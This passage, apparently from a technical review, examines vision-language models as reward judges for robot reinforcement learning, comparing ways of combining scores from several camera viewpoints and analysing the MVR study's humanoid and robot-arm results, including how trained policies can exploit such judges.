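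In a small grid, a program can score every possible state once and store the scores in a table. This cut training time with CLIP on the green-square task from more than 10 hours to minutes. A robot arm has too many possible positions for such a table. The students suggest scoring only every few steps and interpolating between them, but they did not try it.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* queries the VLM only once, at the end of each episode. In a 50-step reaching episode, that would mean one query instead of 50, but the policy would have to learn from a single score which of its actions had helped. The VLM can also misjudge depth in the final image just as easily as in an earlier one.

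### Evidence from newer judges

No one appears to have published a replication of the reaching experiment with a judge from 2026, but newer studies show that current judges still depend on the camera. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same simulated execution from two cameras. Switching cameras changed the total reward by 18.5% for ReWiND, an earlier model, and by 3.2% for DiTaR, the paper's own model. A perfect reward would not change, because the robot did the same thing. However, a reward that stays the same can still be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake from both cameras.

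In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) identify motion along the viewing direction as one cause of unreliable scores. They studied Robometer, a reward model that estimates progress from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, its estimates for the same state in a simulated cube-picking task typically varied between cameras by 0.041–0.057. Giving the model the camera's position and direction reduced this variation to 0.034–0.048. These figures come from single training runs, and the team has not yet trained a policy on the resulting rewards.

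Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the camera misses the decisive evidence. They had 27 judges score recordings of real robots and compared clear and obstructed views of the same runs. They measured performance with macro-F1, which weights detecting progress and detecting setbacks equally and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | Clear view | Obstructed view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
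| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Nearly every judge did worse with the obstructed view, and none of the interfaces let a judge report that it lacked evidence. When the picture showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. The Stanford prompt told Gemma to treat a hidden target as a good sign, but these judges made a similar mistake without that instruction.

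Policies can learn to exploit newer judges in other ways. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a policy trained on Qwen3-VL's verdicts earned increasing reward on a nut-assembly task while its true success stayed at zero across five runs. The judge often declared success before the robot had finished. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found policies that earned reward by acting on the wrong object. *SOLE-R1* (2026) set out to test whether its judge is less vulnerable to reward hacking than GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, but none of its six stated hypotheses concerns the camera's position. It remains an open question whether a policy trained against one of these newer judges would still line up with the camera.

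## How can scores from several viewpoints be combined?

The Stanford students did not have to combine scores, because each copy of their environment had only one camera. A system that renders every state from several cameras must turn the results into a single reward. Let $V$ be the number of cameras, $\psi_v(s)$ the picture of state $s$ from camera $v$, and $r_v(s)$ the judge's score of that picture. For judges that compare embeddings, let $\mathbf{x}_v$ be the picture's embedding and $\mathbf{g}$ the instruction's, both scaled to length one.

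| Rule | Reward for state $s$ | Work for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of scores | $\frac{1}{V}\sum_v r_v(s)$ | $V$ scores |
| Minimum | $\min_v r_v(s)$ | $V$ scores |
| Averaged features | $\cos(\bar{\mathbf{x}}, \mathbf{g})$, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \mathbf{x}_v$ | $V$ image embeddings |
| One random view | $r_v(s)$, with a new random $v$ each episode | one score |
| Joint query | $\text{VLM}(l, \psi_1(s), \dots, \psi_V(s), c)$ | one longer query |

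The worked examples and derivations below are the text's own.

### Mean or minimum

Suppose four cameras record three executions of a task.

| Execution | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that looks right from three cameras | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.3 |
| Success in clear view | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Success with one camera blocked | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

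The mean ranks the failure above the clear success, since three perfect scores outweigh the score from the one camera that shows the fault. This can happen only because the judge gives real successes less than full marks. Adding cameras that miss the fault makes the problem worse. With two such cameras instead of three, the failure's mean would be 0.767 and the clear success would rank higher.

The minimum ranks the clear success far above the failure, but gives the blocked success only 0.2. While the blocked camera's score stays at 0.2, improvements visible from the other three cameras can't raise the reward, so the policy can't learn from them. The minimum is also noisier than the mean. If the four scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, the mean halves that spread, while the minimum reduces it by only about 30%.

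Neither rule ranks both successes above the failure. The failure scores higher than the blocked success from every camera, so any rule whose result never falls when a score rises must rank the failure at least as high. The failure's fourth score is low because the picture shows a fault, while the blocked success's is low because the picture shows nothing useful, but the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

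If the judge could report missing evidence, the program could leave out the blocked camera, and the blocked success would get 0.8 under either rule. The judges that Liang and colleagues tested could not do this, but their survey lists one model, ProgressLM, that can return "unanswerable". However, leaving out blocked cameras would let the policy hide a failure. If it moved the robot's arm in front of the fourth camera during the failed execution, the remaining scores would all be 1.0.

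### How well averaging works in tests

Published work usually averages the scores. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) averages its reward for generated robot videos equally over three camera views. *Shape of Thought* (2026), which evaluates the assembly of objects from four sides, argues that a relation between parts must hold up across viewpoints to get a high mean. But the failure described above had a high mean, 0.825, despite a clearly low score from one view. The case for using the minimum instead still rests on arithmetic, because no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy on the minimum over views.

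Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, using the mean of six cameras' scores as the reward. They used a CLIP-style judge and the goal-baseline formula, with separate instructions for approaching, aligning and grasping. The six scores for a single frame differed substantially, and their mean varied more smoothly over an episode than the score from one wide-angle camera. The full system reached about 98% success, while versions with one instruction for the whole task failed with both six cameras and one. The paper reports no version with separate instructions and a single camera, so the experiments do not show how much the extra cameras contributed.

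Two of the six cameras point in directions only about 11 degrees apart, so two nearly identical views get a third of the weight in the mean.

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP, with six training objectives on the same 132 expert demonstrations. Three cameras recorded each moment, and training switched between them at random to encourage features that do not depend on the viewpoint. They then scored three tasks left out of training, using each camera alone and the average of all three.

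They measured *ordering accuracy*, which is how often the model picks the better of two moments, as judged by the simulator's reward, in 10,000 pairs per task from random and imperfect attempts. They also measured *expert-progress correlation*, which is how closely the scores rise with time over 50 expert demonstrations. The table shows on how many of the six objectives the average beat the best single camera, and on how many it beat a typical camera, meaning the mean of the three single-camera results.

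| Task | Accuracy: beat best camera | Accuracy: beat typical camera | Correlation: beat best camera | Correlation: beat typical camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Opening a drawer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Opening a door | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The average beat the best camera in 16 of 36 comparisons and a typical camera in 23. The second comparison is fairer because a designer rarely knows in advance which camera will be best. But the benefit depends on the task and the measure. On the drawer task, for every objective, averaging improved correlation but reduced accuracy compared with a typical camera.

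Accuracy is the more relevant measure for reward hacking because it includes bad attempts, whereas the other measure uses expert demonstrations, which contain no failures that could be overrated. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy, so neither measure shows what one would learn.

For three objectives on the drawer task, averaging the cameras' scores was less accurate than using the worst single camera. This can happen because a mean depends on the size of score differences as well as their direction, so one camera with a large error can outweigh two that are correct by a small margin. Putting each camera's scores on a common scale might help, but the paper does not test this.

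Averaging scores from a good camera with scores from a poor one can also give a worse result than using the good camera alone. Tu and colleagues tested the original Robometer, without fine-tuning, on 30 simulated cube-picking trajectories. The best of five cameras gave a correlation of 0.788. Averaging its scores with those from the worst camera gave 0.434, and averaging the scores from all five gave 0.501.

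### Whether views make independent mistakes

Averaging works best when cameras make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel. Roy and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their best objective trains the model to place later frames closer to the instruction than earlier ones. On the button task, its mean accuracy across the three single cameras was 74.6%. If the cameras' mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. Averaging the scores gave 76.4%, so most of the mistakes were probably shared.

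Averaging scores across viewpoints can lower accuracy when the viewpoints share a bias. On the same task, the model without fine-tuning was about 45% accurate from each camera, slightly worse than guessing, and averaging lowered this to 40.5%. The average removed some of the variation between cameras but kept their shared tendency to favor the wrong answer.

Using different judges does not guarantee much improvement either. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts. When at least one judge in a pair misjudged an attempt, both did so only 28% of the time, on average across pairs. Yet a majority vote of the best three judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. On assembly tasks that depend on precise contact, the vote scored 0.55, close to chance.

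Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges tended to declare success when the evidence was ambiguous, so several unclear views could all produce errors in the same direction. These results compare judges rather than viewpoints, but a single judge scoring several views has the same biases each time.

Some methods treat agreement between views as a sign of reliability. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026), a study of text-to-3D generation, gives more weight to views whose training signal agrees with the consensus, and reports only a partial benefit. A similar rule applied to reward scores could be harmful. In the four-camera example, it would give less weight to the only camera that shows the fault.

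### One random camera per episode

Like the alternating cameras in the reaching project, one random camera per episode can give the mean's expected reward without extra queries. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states that a policy $\pi$ produces. If the policy can neither observe nor influence the choice of camera, the distribution of $\tau$ does not depend on $v$, and the order of averaging does not matter:

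$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_v(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{1}{V}\sum_v r_v(s_t)\Big].$$

The random camera therefore shares the mean's weakness. On average, the failure in the example would still earn 0.825, scoring 1.0 in three out of four episodes and 0.3 in the other. The reward also varies more between episodes, so training may need more episodes. MVR, a method covered in the next section, also samples views.

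A policy that can observe which camera is active can use a different fake for each camera. Suppose two cameras are each used half the time, and an honest success scores 0.8 from both. One fake scores 1.0 from the front and 0.3 from the side, and another does the reverse. A policy that can't tell which camera is active averages 0.65 with either fake, so it does better with the honest success. A policy that can tell may use the matching fake every time and score 1.0.

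If the policy can influence which camera is used, it can steer towards the one that gives the highest score, and the reward for a state becomes $\max_v r_v(s)$. A camera on the robot's wrist raises a related problem even when the camera is chosen at random, because every movement of the arm changes the viewpoint.

### Averaging features before scoring

With an embedding-based judge, a program can average the pictures' features first and compute one cosine with the instruction. The result looks like an average score but differs from it:

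$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{x}}, \mathbf{g}) = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert} = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \mathbf{x}_v \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the mean of the separate cosines. The denominator is the length of the averaged feature, which is 1 only if all views have identical features. If $\rho$ is the average similarity between two different views, then

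$$\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{V} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{V}\Big)\rho.$$

If two views each score 0.3 and their features have a similarity of 0.6, the averaged feature has length $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$, so the combined score is $0.3/0.894 \approx 0.335$, which is higher than either view's score. With four such views, it would be about 0.359.

Disagreement between views thus *raises* the score whenever the mean cosine is positive. A policy could gain by reaching a state that looks different from each side, such as one that looks right from only one side. The gain is small, but many of the useful differences between CLIP scores are also small, as in the green-square exercise.

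For the plain CLIP score, not rescaling the averaged feature to unit length fixes the problem, because its dot product with the instruction is then exactly the mean cosine. This does not work for the goal-baseline reward, which subtracts a squared distance. At $\alpha = 0$, the two views in the example would score 0.4 instead of 0.3. Averaging the final scores, as Ateş and colleagues did, avoids the problem in both cases. The bonus is relevant to Pose2CLIP, a distilled model discussed later, because that model uses averaged features.

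### All pictures in one query

A joint query avoids the limits of combining separate scores because the judge receives the pictures themselves. The judge can, in principle, detect that the arm blocks one camera and use the others. It could also estimate depth by triangulation, which is impossible with averaged scores because a score does not contain the object's position in the picture.

The strongest evidence for joint scoring comes from models trained to do it. Across four simulated tasks, Tu and colleagues' joint model had 41–69% less error in estimating progress than the average of two separate estimates. Their joint model also received the cameras' positions, but that explains little of the gain. For cube-picking with one camera far outside the range used in training, the error fell in stages:

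| How the two views were combined | Mean error in progress (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Average of separate estimates | 0.101 |
| Both views in one sequence | 0.049 |
| Pictures from the same moment processed together, with longer training | 0.037 |
| The same, with camera positions | 0.034 |

The third row addresses a weakness of ordinary language models. They process their input in order, so they normally process the first camera's picture without information from the second, and the order of the cameras can affect the result. Tu and colleagues let pictures from the same moment exchange information in both directions.

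On three real-robot tasks, the joint model reduced the average error from 0.103 to 0.081. Those recordings contained no failed attempts, so the result does not show whether joint scoring rejects convincing failures. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) also found that learned fusion helped. On a cabinet-use task, combining three cameras on the robot reduced the error from 5.90% with the best single camera to 4.11%.

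General-purpose VLMs may not get the same benefit from extra pictures in the prompt. *SOLE-R1* compared prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini as reward models on ten simple simulated tasks. Policies succeeded more often when the judge received only the external camera's pictures than when it also received those from the robot's wrist. The wrist view was often blocked or filled by the gripper. This test is especially relevant because it measured the trained policies' success, but it covered only one kind of extra camera, and newer versions have since replaced the models.

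*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) combines ten frames from the main camera with the final frame from each of the other cameras in a single query to the judge. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by one type of robot, but Chen did not test it on the same attempts without the extra cameras.

### Choosing a better view

One informative picture may be more useful than several poor ones combined. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) trains a model to move a camera before answering a question about a simulated house. On one of its benchmarks, the average score was 42.4 from the starting view and 84.9 from the target view. *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues, 2026) chooses camera movements by *answerability*, a VLM's estimate of whether a view is enough to answer the question. A smaller model learns to predict this estimate, so the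 system does not have to render every possible view.

Results are less consistent for judging robots. Tu and colleagues found that weighting cameras by visibility gave a correlation of 0.646 on a peg-insertion task, lower than the 0.743 from equal weights. Navasardyan and colleagues had a VLM find the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome, then cropped fixed-camera recordings to that area. This raised the best judge's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797; it corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

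None of these experiments trained a policy against the selection method. During training, the robot's movements affect which views look clear, so a policy could learn to hide a fault from every view the selector can choose. Choosing the camera at random before each episode prevents the policy from influencing the choice, but that camera may miss evidence that a good selector would have found.

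## Do more viewpoints produce better behaviour?

Most of the comparisons in the last section scored existing recordings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with one to four cameras and compared the results. Their method, Multi-View Video Reward Shaping (*MVR*), uses video because scores for still images fail on tasks such as running, however many cameras there are.

### Why still images reward holding a pose

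If a judge scores one picture at a time, the total reward for an episode of $T$ steps has a simple upper limit:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t) \le T \max_s R(s).$$

When each image is scored separately, a policy earns the most by holding the highest-scoring pose it can. Suppose the four main poses of a stride score 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.26 for "a humanoid robot running". A robot that runs averages 0.265 per step, while one that balances in the first pose earns 0.30. The higher score may be correct, since that pose may look the most like running. Averaging over four cameras doesn't help, because each score still describes a single instant. Rocamonde and colleagues avoided this problem because all eight of their humanoid tasks were postures.

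A video can show whether the legs move, but scoring video does not always solve the problem. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog to walk using scores from ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that embeds short videos. ViCLIP scored eight frames at a time. The dog held one pose. The humanoid took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture. On the simulator's own walking reward, the humanoid scored 26 and the dog 15, compared with 275 and 280 for policies trained on that reward directly. Even so, most of the 25 people who rated the videos accepted the humanoid's movement as walking.

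The choice of video model also matters. The team's own method derives a reward from a text-to-video generator. It scored 146 and 60, and the dog appeared to take steps.

### How MVR turns one camera per episode into a reward

MVR also uses ViCLIP, but adds a reward based on its output to the *task reward*, the formula that the benchmark's designers wrote for each task. After every ninth episode, the program renders the robot's movements from one of four cameras, placed at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The paper's text describes choosing the camera at random, while its pseudocode rotates through the cameras in a fixed order, but each camera should film about a quarter of the videos either way. The policy has no information about which camera will film it, so it can't learn a different fake movement for each camera.

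The program cuts the video into segments of 64 frames, and ViCLIP gives each segment $o$ a similarity $\psi(o, l)$ to the instruction $l$. These scores are used to train a small network $f$, the *relevance function*, which assigns a value to the simulator's state. The program can then use $f$ to reward the policy at every step of every episode, including the eight in nine that it never renders.

To train $f$, the program takes two segments, $o$ and $o'$, and the state sequences behind them, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}'$. Let $\bar f(\mathbf{s})$ be the average of $f$ over a sequence, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The Bradley–Terry model gives two probabilities that the first segment is better, one based on the videos and one on the states:

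$$p_{\text{vid}} = \sigma\big(\psi(o,l) - \psi(o',l)\big), \qquad p_{\text{state}} = \sigma\big(\bar f(\mathbf{s}) - \bar f(\mathbf{s}')\big).$$

Training brings the second probability towards the first by minimising

$$L_{\text{match}} = -p_{\text{vid}} \log p_{\text{state}} - (1 - p_{\text{vid}}) \log(1 - p_{\text{state}}).$$

Unlike Wang and colleagues' comparisons, these also keep the size of the preference.

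The loss for a pair is smallest when the two probabilities are equal, which means $f$ reproduces the difference between the judge's scores. A mistake that ViCLIP makes consistently will therefore carry over into $f$.

Random cameras do help with one kind of error. Suppose camera $v$ adds a fixed amount $b_v$ to every score, for instance because front views show the body more clearly. If camera $v$ films one episode and camera $v'$ films another, the difference between the episodes' scores shifts by $b_v - b_{v'}$. Each camera is equally likely to film either episode, so this error favours each episode equally often and acts as noise instead of a steady bias.

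A fault that only one camera shows, however, lowers the score only when that camera is filming, so $f$ learns something close to the mean score over cameras. In that mean, several views that hide the fault can outweigh the one that shows it.

MVR's second loss aims to reduce the noise. The network first turns each state into an embedding $g(s)$, and $f(s)$ is the dot product of that embedding with a learned vector. If $\bar g(\mathbf{s})$ is the average embedding of a sequence, the regulariser is

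$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big|\psi(o_i, o_j) - \bar g(\mathbf{s}_i) \cdot \bar g(\mathbf{s}_j)\big|,$$

where $\psi(o_i, o_j)$ is the similarity between two videos. Sequences that look alike on video should thus have similar embeddings. The network receives no information about the camera, so it has to find one embedding for a movement that fits the videos from all sides. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. When the team removed the regulariser, performance became unstable, and when they fitted $f$ directly to ViCLIP's scores, it got worse.

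### A reward that weakens near the best episodes

The slides for *MVR* warn that a visual reward of constant strength can teach a robot to avoid finishing a task in order to keep an attractive pose. To prevent this, the program keeps a *reference set* of the ten highest-scoring state sequences so far and compares each new state $s$ with states $s'$ from that set:

$$r_{\text{VLM}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\big], \qquad r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\, r_{\text{VLM}}(s).$$

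The team tried weights $w$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and the best value depended on the task.

The paper describes $r_{\text{VLM}}$ as approaching zero once the policy matches the reference set, but the formula does not do that. If $f(s) = f(s')$, the result is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Since $f$ lies between −1 and 1, the possible values are:

| $f(s) - f(s')$ | Value of $r_{\text{VLM}}$ | Gain per small unit of improvement in $f$ |
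|---|---|---|
| −2 (worst possible) | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (matches the reference) | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 (best possible) | −0.13 | 0.12 |

The incentive to improve weakens by less than half between the worst state and a match. The task reward guides behaviour instead only to the extent that its incentives are stronger.

The team measured the fading on 100 attempts at a sitting task. In the last 100 steps of successful attempts, the average size of $r_{\text{VLM}}$ was about 23% of its value early in training. For the printed formula to give this result, the final states must score at least 0.46 above the reference set on average. This is possible if the set includes the robot's approach as well as the finished pose, but the code may also differ from the formula.

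The judge's scores determine which episodes enter the reference set, so a bad episode with a high score becomes an example for the policy to copy. Each filmed episode is also recorded by only one camera. If ViCLIP scores front views higher, an episode filmed from the front is more likely to enter the set, and the paper describes no correction for this.

Training failed with $r_{\text{VLM}}$ alone. Returns (total task reward over an episode) were 7.7 for standing, 1.5 for running, 0.8 for crossing slopes and 2.6 for sitting, out of a possible 1,000. This may be because the formula gives a negative reward at every step, so if an episode ends when the robot falls, falling quickly earns the least negative total. That would be the reverse of the CartPole problem, where any positive reward trains the agent to stay upright. The team did not test this explanation, and $f$ may instead give too little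 guidance to a robot that cannot yet stand.

### Results on 19 tasks

Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested policies on nine tasks from *HumanoidBench* (2024), which simulates a full-sized humanoid robot, and ten from Meta-World, which simulates a robot arm. They trained the humanoid policies for 10 million steps, using three runs per task, each with a different random seed. They trained the arm policies for 1 million steps, using five runs per task. A humanoid run took about four hours on one graphics card because ViCLIP is small and the program renders few episodes.

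Every method in the table below used the benchmark's task reward and the same learning algorithm, TQC. The first column shows TQC with no visual reward. VLM-RM adds Rocamonde and colleagues' still-image CLIP score. RoboCLIP compares a video with the instruction, but gives only one reward, at the end of each episode. The team replaced RoboCLIP's original video model with ViCLIP to make the comparison fairer. The results are mean returns with standard deviations, and the last column shows the benchmark's success threshold.

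| Task | Task reward alone | MVR | VLM-RM | RoboCLIP | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 927 ± 2 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 700 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 749 ± 57 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 700 |
| Stair | 283 ± 121 | 209 ± 166 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 700 |
| Slide | 515 ± 106 | 735 ± 143 | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 700 |
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 919 ± 29 | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 800 |
| Sit_Simple | 822 ± 101 | 861 ± 19 | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 750 |
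| Sit_Hard | 512 ± 155 | 757 ± 109 | 323 ± 46 | 559 ± 192 | 750 |
| Balance_Simple | 257 ± 54 | 300 ± 58 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 800 |
| Balance_Hard | 92 ± 11 | 96 ± 11 | 107 ± 25 | 97 ± 18 | 800 |

Slide requires the robot to walk up and down slopes. In Sit_Hard, the chair starts in a random place and moves if the robot pushes it.

MVR had the highest mean on six of the nine tasks. It scored lower than training on the task reward alone on Stair, and lower than VLM-RM on both balancing tasks. DreamerV3, another algorithm trained only on the task reward, also scored higher than MVR on Sit_Simple, with a return of 891.

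VLM-RM's drop on Run, from 648 to 15, fits the argument about held poses. But VLM-RM also did much worse than the task reward alone on both sitting tasks, where the goal is to hold a pose, so still images can't explain all of its failures. Better evidence for using video is that MVR performed worse when the team replaced ViCLIP's video scores with CLIP's still-image scores.

The wording of the instruction may have contributed to the result on Stair. ViCLIP compared the videos with "a humanoid robot walking", which doesn't mention stairs. But MVR helped on Slide, which used the same sentence.

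The gains were smaller on the robot-arm tasks. Average success was 54% for MVR, 51% for RoboCLIP, 47% for VLM-RM and 44% for the task reward alone. All four methods solved the same three tasks every time. MVR did worse than the task reward alone at pushing a block backwards (50% against 60%), worse than VLM-RM at hammering (20% against 40%), and worse than RoboCLIP at pushing a cylinder and at unplugging a peg. According to the paper's text, MVR did worse than the task reward alone on four of the 19 tasks, but its tables show only two, Stair and pushing backwards.

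The team also removed the detailed task rewards from the arm tasks and kept only a signal for success. MVR still averaged 51% success, and its success at hammering rose from 20% to 90%. But it never succeeded on four of the other tasks. The paper does not report results for the success signal alone, so it is unclear how much of the 51% came from the visual reward.

### How much the extra cameras contributed

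The comparisons above change several things at once, including the judge, the use of video and how scores become a reward. To isolate the effect of the cameras, the team trained MVR on four tasks with each camera alone and compared the returns with those from choosing randomly among all four cameras.

| Task | 0° only | 90° only | 180° only | 270° only | Random view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 ± 33 | 929 ± 11 | 912 ± 27 | 931 ± 32 | 919 ± 29 |
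| Run | 611 ± 294 | 651 ± 165 | 875 ± 6 | 568 ± 159 | 749 ± 57 |
| Slide | 560 ± 0 | 639 ± 131 | 647 ± 155 | 658 ± 206 | 735 ± 143 |
| Sit_Hard | 528 ± 177 | 659 ± 164 | 452 ± 211 | 724 ± 112 | 757 ± 109 |

The paper's main claim about viewpoints is that going from one view to four raises returns by 98 on Run, 96 on Slide and 98 on Sit_Hard, which takes all three past the threshold for success. These numbers equal the difference between the last column and the 90-degree column. Other single cameras give quite different gains:

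| Task | Gain over the 90° camera | Gain over the average single camera | Gain over the best single camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | −11 | −3 | −13 |
| Run | +98 | +73 | −126 |
| Slide | +96 | +109 | +77 |
| Sit_Hard | +98 | +166 | +33 |

The middle column is the relevant one for a designer who doesn't know which camera is best, and by that comparison random views do better on every task except Stand. One camera is enough for Stand, where every version scored above 900. When the team tried two and three cameras, returns on the other three tasks tended to rise with the number of cameras, though not steadily.

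On Run, the 180-degree camera alone did better than random views, 875 against 749. With random views, only a quarter of the videos come from that camera, and the rest come from cameras that did much worse on their own. Two of those cameras, at 0 and 270 degrees, produced lower returns than the task reward without any judge.

In the sitting task, the two side cameras, at 90 and 270 degrees, averaged 691, and the other two averaged 490. The team attributes this to the distance between robot and chair being easier to judge from the side. From the front or back, much of that distance lies along the line of sight, where a single picture shows it poorly, as it did the gripper's error in the reaching task.

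With three runs per entry, most of these differences are uncertain. Each of the three headline gains is smaller than its standard error, which is between about 101 and 114 points. On both Slide and Sit_Hard, the random-view average passed the threshold, but the spread implies that at least one of the three runs missed it. The loss to the 180-degree camera on Run is the clearest difference in the table, at nearly four times its standard error. The spread of exactly zero for Slide at 0 degrees suggests a single run or a reporting error.

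The results are also uncertain because the appendix, in a comparison with the original RoboCLIP program, lists different returns for MVR without explaining why. It gives 581 on Run, 622 on Slide and 705 on Sit_Hard. With those figures, random views would do worse than the 90-degree camera on Run and Slide, and their gain over it on Sit_Hard would shrink to 46.

Changing the scoring model or the learning algorithm can matter as much as adding cameras. Using a smaller version of ViCLIP lowered the return on Run from 749 to 517 but raised it on Slide from 735 to 779. With soft actor-critic instead of TQC, adding MVR reduced the return on Sit_Hard from 264 to 172.

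### Four views at once, and views from the wrist

Luo, Zhang and colleagues also rendered all four views of each filmed episode and gave them to ViCLIP together. This required four times as much rendering and encoding as one random view, but performed worse on all four tasks.

| Task | Task reward alone | Four views together | One random view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 879 | 919 |
| Run | 648 | 673 | 749 |
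| Slide | 515 | 596 | 735 |
| Sit_Hard | 512 | 511 | 757 |

The team suggests that joining the videos disrupts the continuity of fast movements. That would not explain the result on Sit_Hard, where four views together gave no gain over the task reward alone. ViCLIP's training data may also have included few synchronised views, whereas Tu and colleagues trained their successful joint model on them. A useful test, still missing, is to score the four videos separately and average the results, which would show whether the problem is the extra views or how they are fed to ViCLIP.

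On the robot-arm tasks, adding a wrist camera barely changed the average success rate, which went from 54% to 51%. It raised success from 60% to 80% on both pushing an object around a wall and unplugging a peg, where contact near the gripper matters, but lowered it from 50% to 20% on pushing a block backwards. *SOLE-R1* also found that a wrist view can make a reward worse.

MVR scored 956 on Pole, compared with 602 for the task reward alone. In this extra task, the humanoid must walk through a dense forest of thin poles that often hide parts of its body. Several cameras should help most in scenes like this, but the team did not report a version with one camera, so the gain can't be credited to the extra views.

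### Why a higher return is weak evidence about hacking

MVR always includes the task reward, whereas the judge supplied the whole reward in the reaching project. On Run, the task reward depends on reaching a forward speed of 5 metres per second, so a robot that merely appears to run when seen from one camera loses much of its reward. This limited how far even the single-camera policies could exploit the judge, and the view ablation can't show how they would have behaved without the task reward.

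The measure of success on the humanoid tasks is also the task reward. That reward is independent of ViCLIP, so a rise in return shows that the visual reward did not simply pull the policy away from the task. But a policy can exploit the task reward too. *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) reports that optimising the sparse rewards in HumanoidBench produces undesirable and unrealistic behaviour, and adds terms for posture and smooth control to correct it.

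Another humanoid study, *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), compares two methods. On stairs, the method with the higher return moves far less naturally, which the paper calls reward hacking. Returns were similar on the other tasks, and across the tasks a large majority of student raters found the movements of the method with the lower return on stairs more natural. A gain of 98 points on Run could therefore come from a better gait or from a strange gait that scores higher under the reward formula.

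The robot-arm results avoid part of this problem because they are based on whether the arm completed the task. However, the team did not repeat the comparison of one to four cameras there. To measure hacking directly, they would need to compare the share of episodes that score well with ViCLIP but fail by a separate standard, for one camera and for four. The paper does not report this share.

### Poor sitting poses that the task reward accepts

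The paper's most direct example of bad behaviour involves errors in the task reward rather than in the judge. The team scored states from 20 episodes of Sit_Hard, produced by a policy trained only on the task reward, with both that reward and MVR's combined reward. The two rewards agreed on the best poses, in which the robot sat firmly with its torso upright, and on clear failures such as falling off the chair.

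The task reward and MVR's scores differed on the cases in between. The task reward was high when the robot sat on the chair's leg, leaned on the chair or perched on its edge, because each pose put the robot close to the chair. MVR gave these unstable poses lower scores. A vision-language model's scores can therefore help correct a faulty reward formula, although they can also be exploited. The *MVR* project page shows that the policy trained with the combined reward sits down successfully, while the policy trained on the task reward alone fails.

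On 100 Sit_Hard attempts, the correlation with success was 0.91 for ViCLIP's raw score, 0.96 for the learned relevance function and 0.98 for the combined reward. The raw score was already a good guide, and the extra training raised the correlation only slightly. Because these correlations come from a fixed set of attempts, they do not show whether a policy could find a bad pose that scores well.

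The example also does not show that several cameras were necessary. A single side view should reveal a robot perched on the edge of a chair, and the paper does not report how the single-camera versions of MVR scored the same poses.

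## What changes when the judge is distilled into a small model?

*Distillation* means training a small model to reproduce a larger judge's output, as Luo and colleagues did with the relevance function in MVR. The small model takes positions and joint angles from the simulator, so the program renders images only to make training examples, not at every step of the policy's training.

Distillation can also help when the judge's view is ambiguous. From the front, a gripper 0.4 m short of its target can look like one that has reached it, so a judge that sees only that view must score both alike. A small model that receives coordinates can distinguish the two positions, but it will score them differently only if its training scores differ. If every training score came from front-camera images, the model learns to give both positions the same high score.

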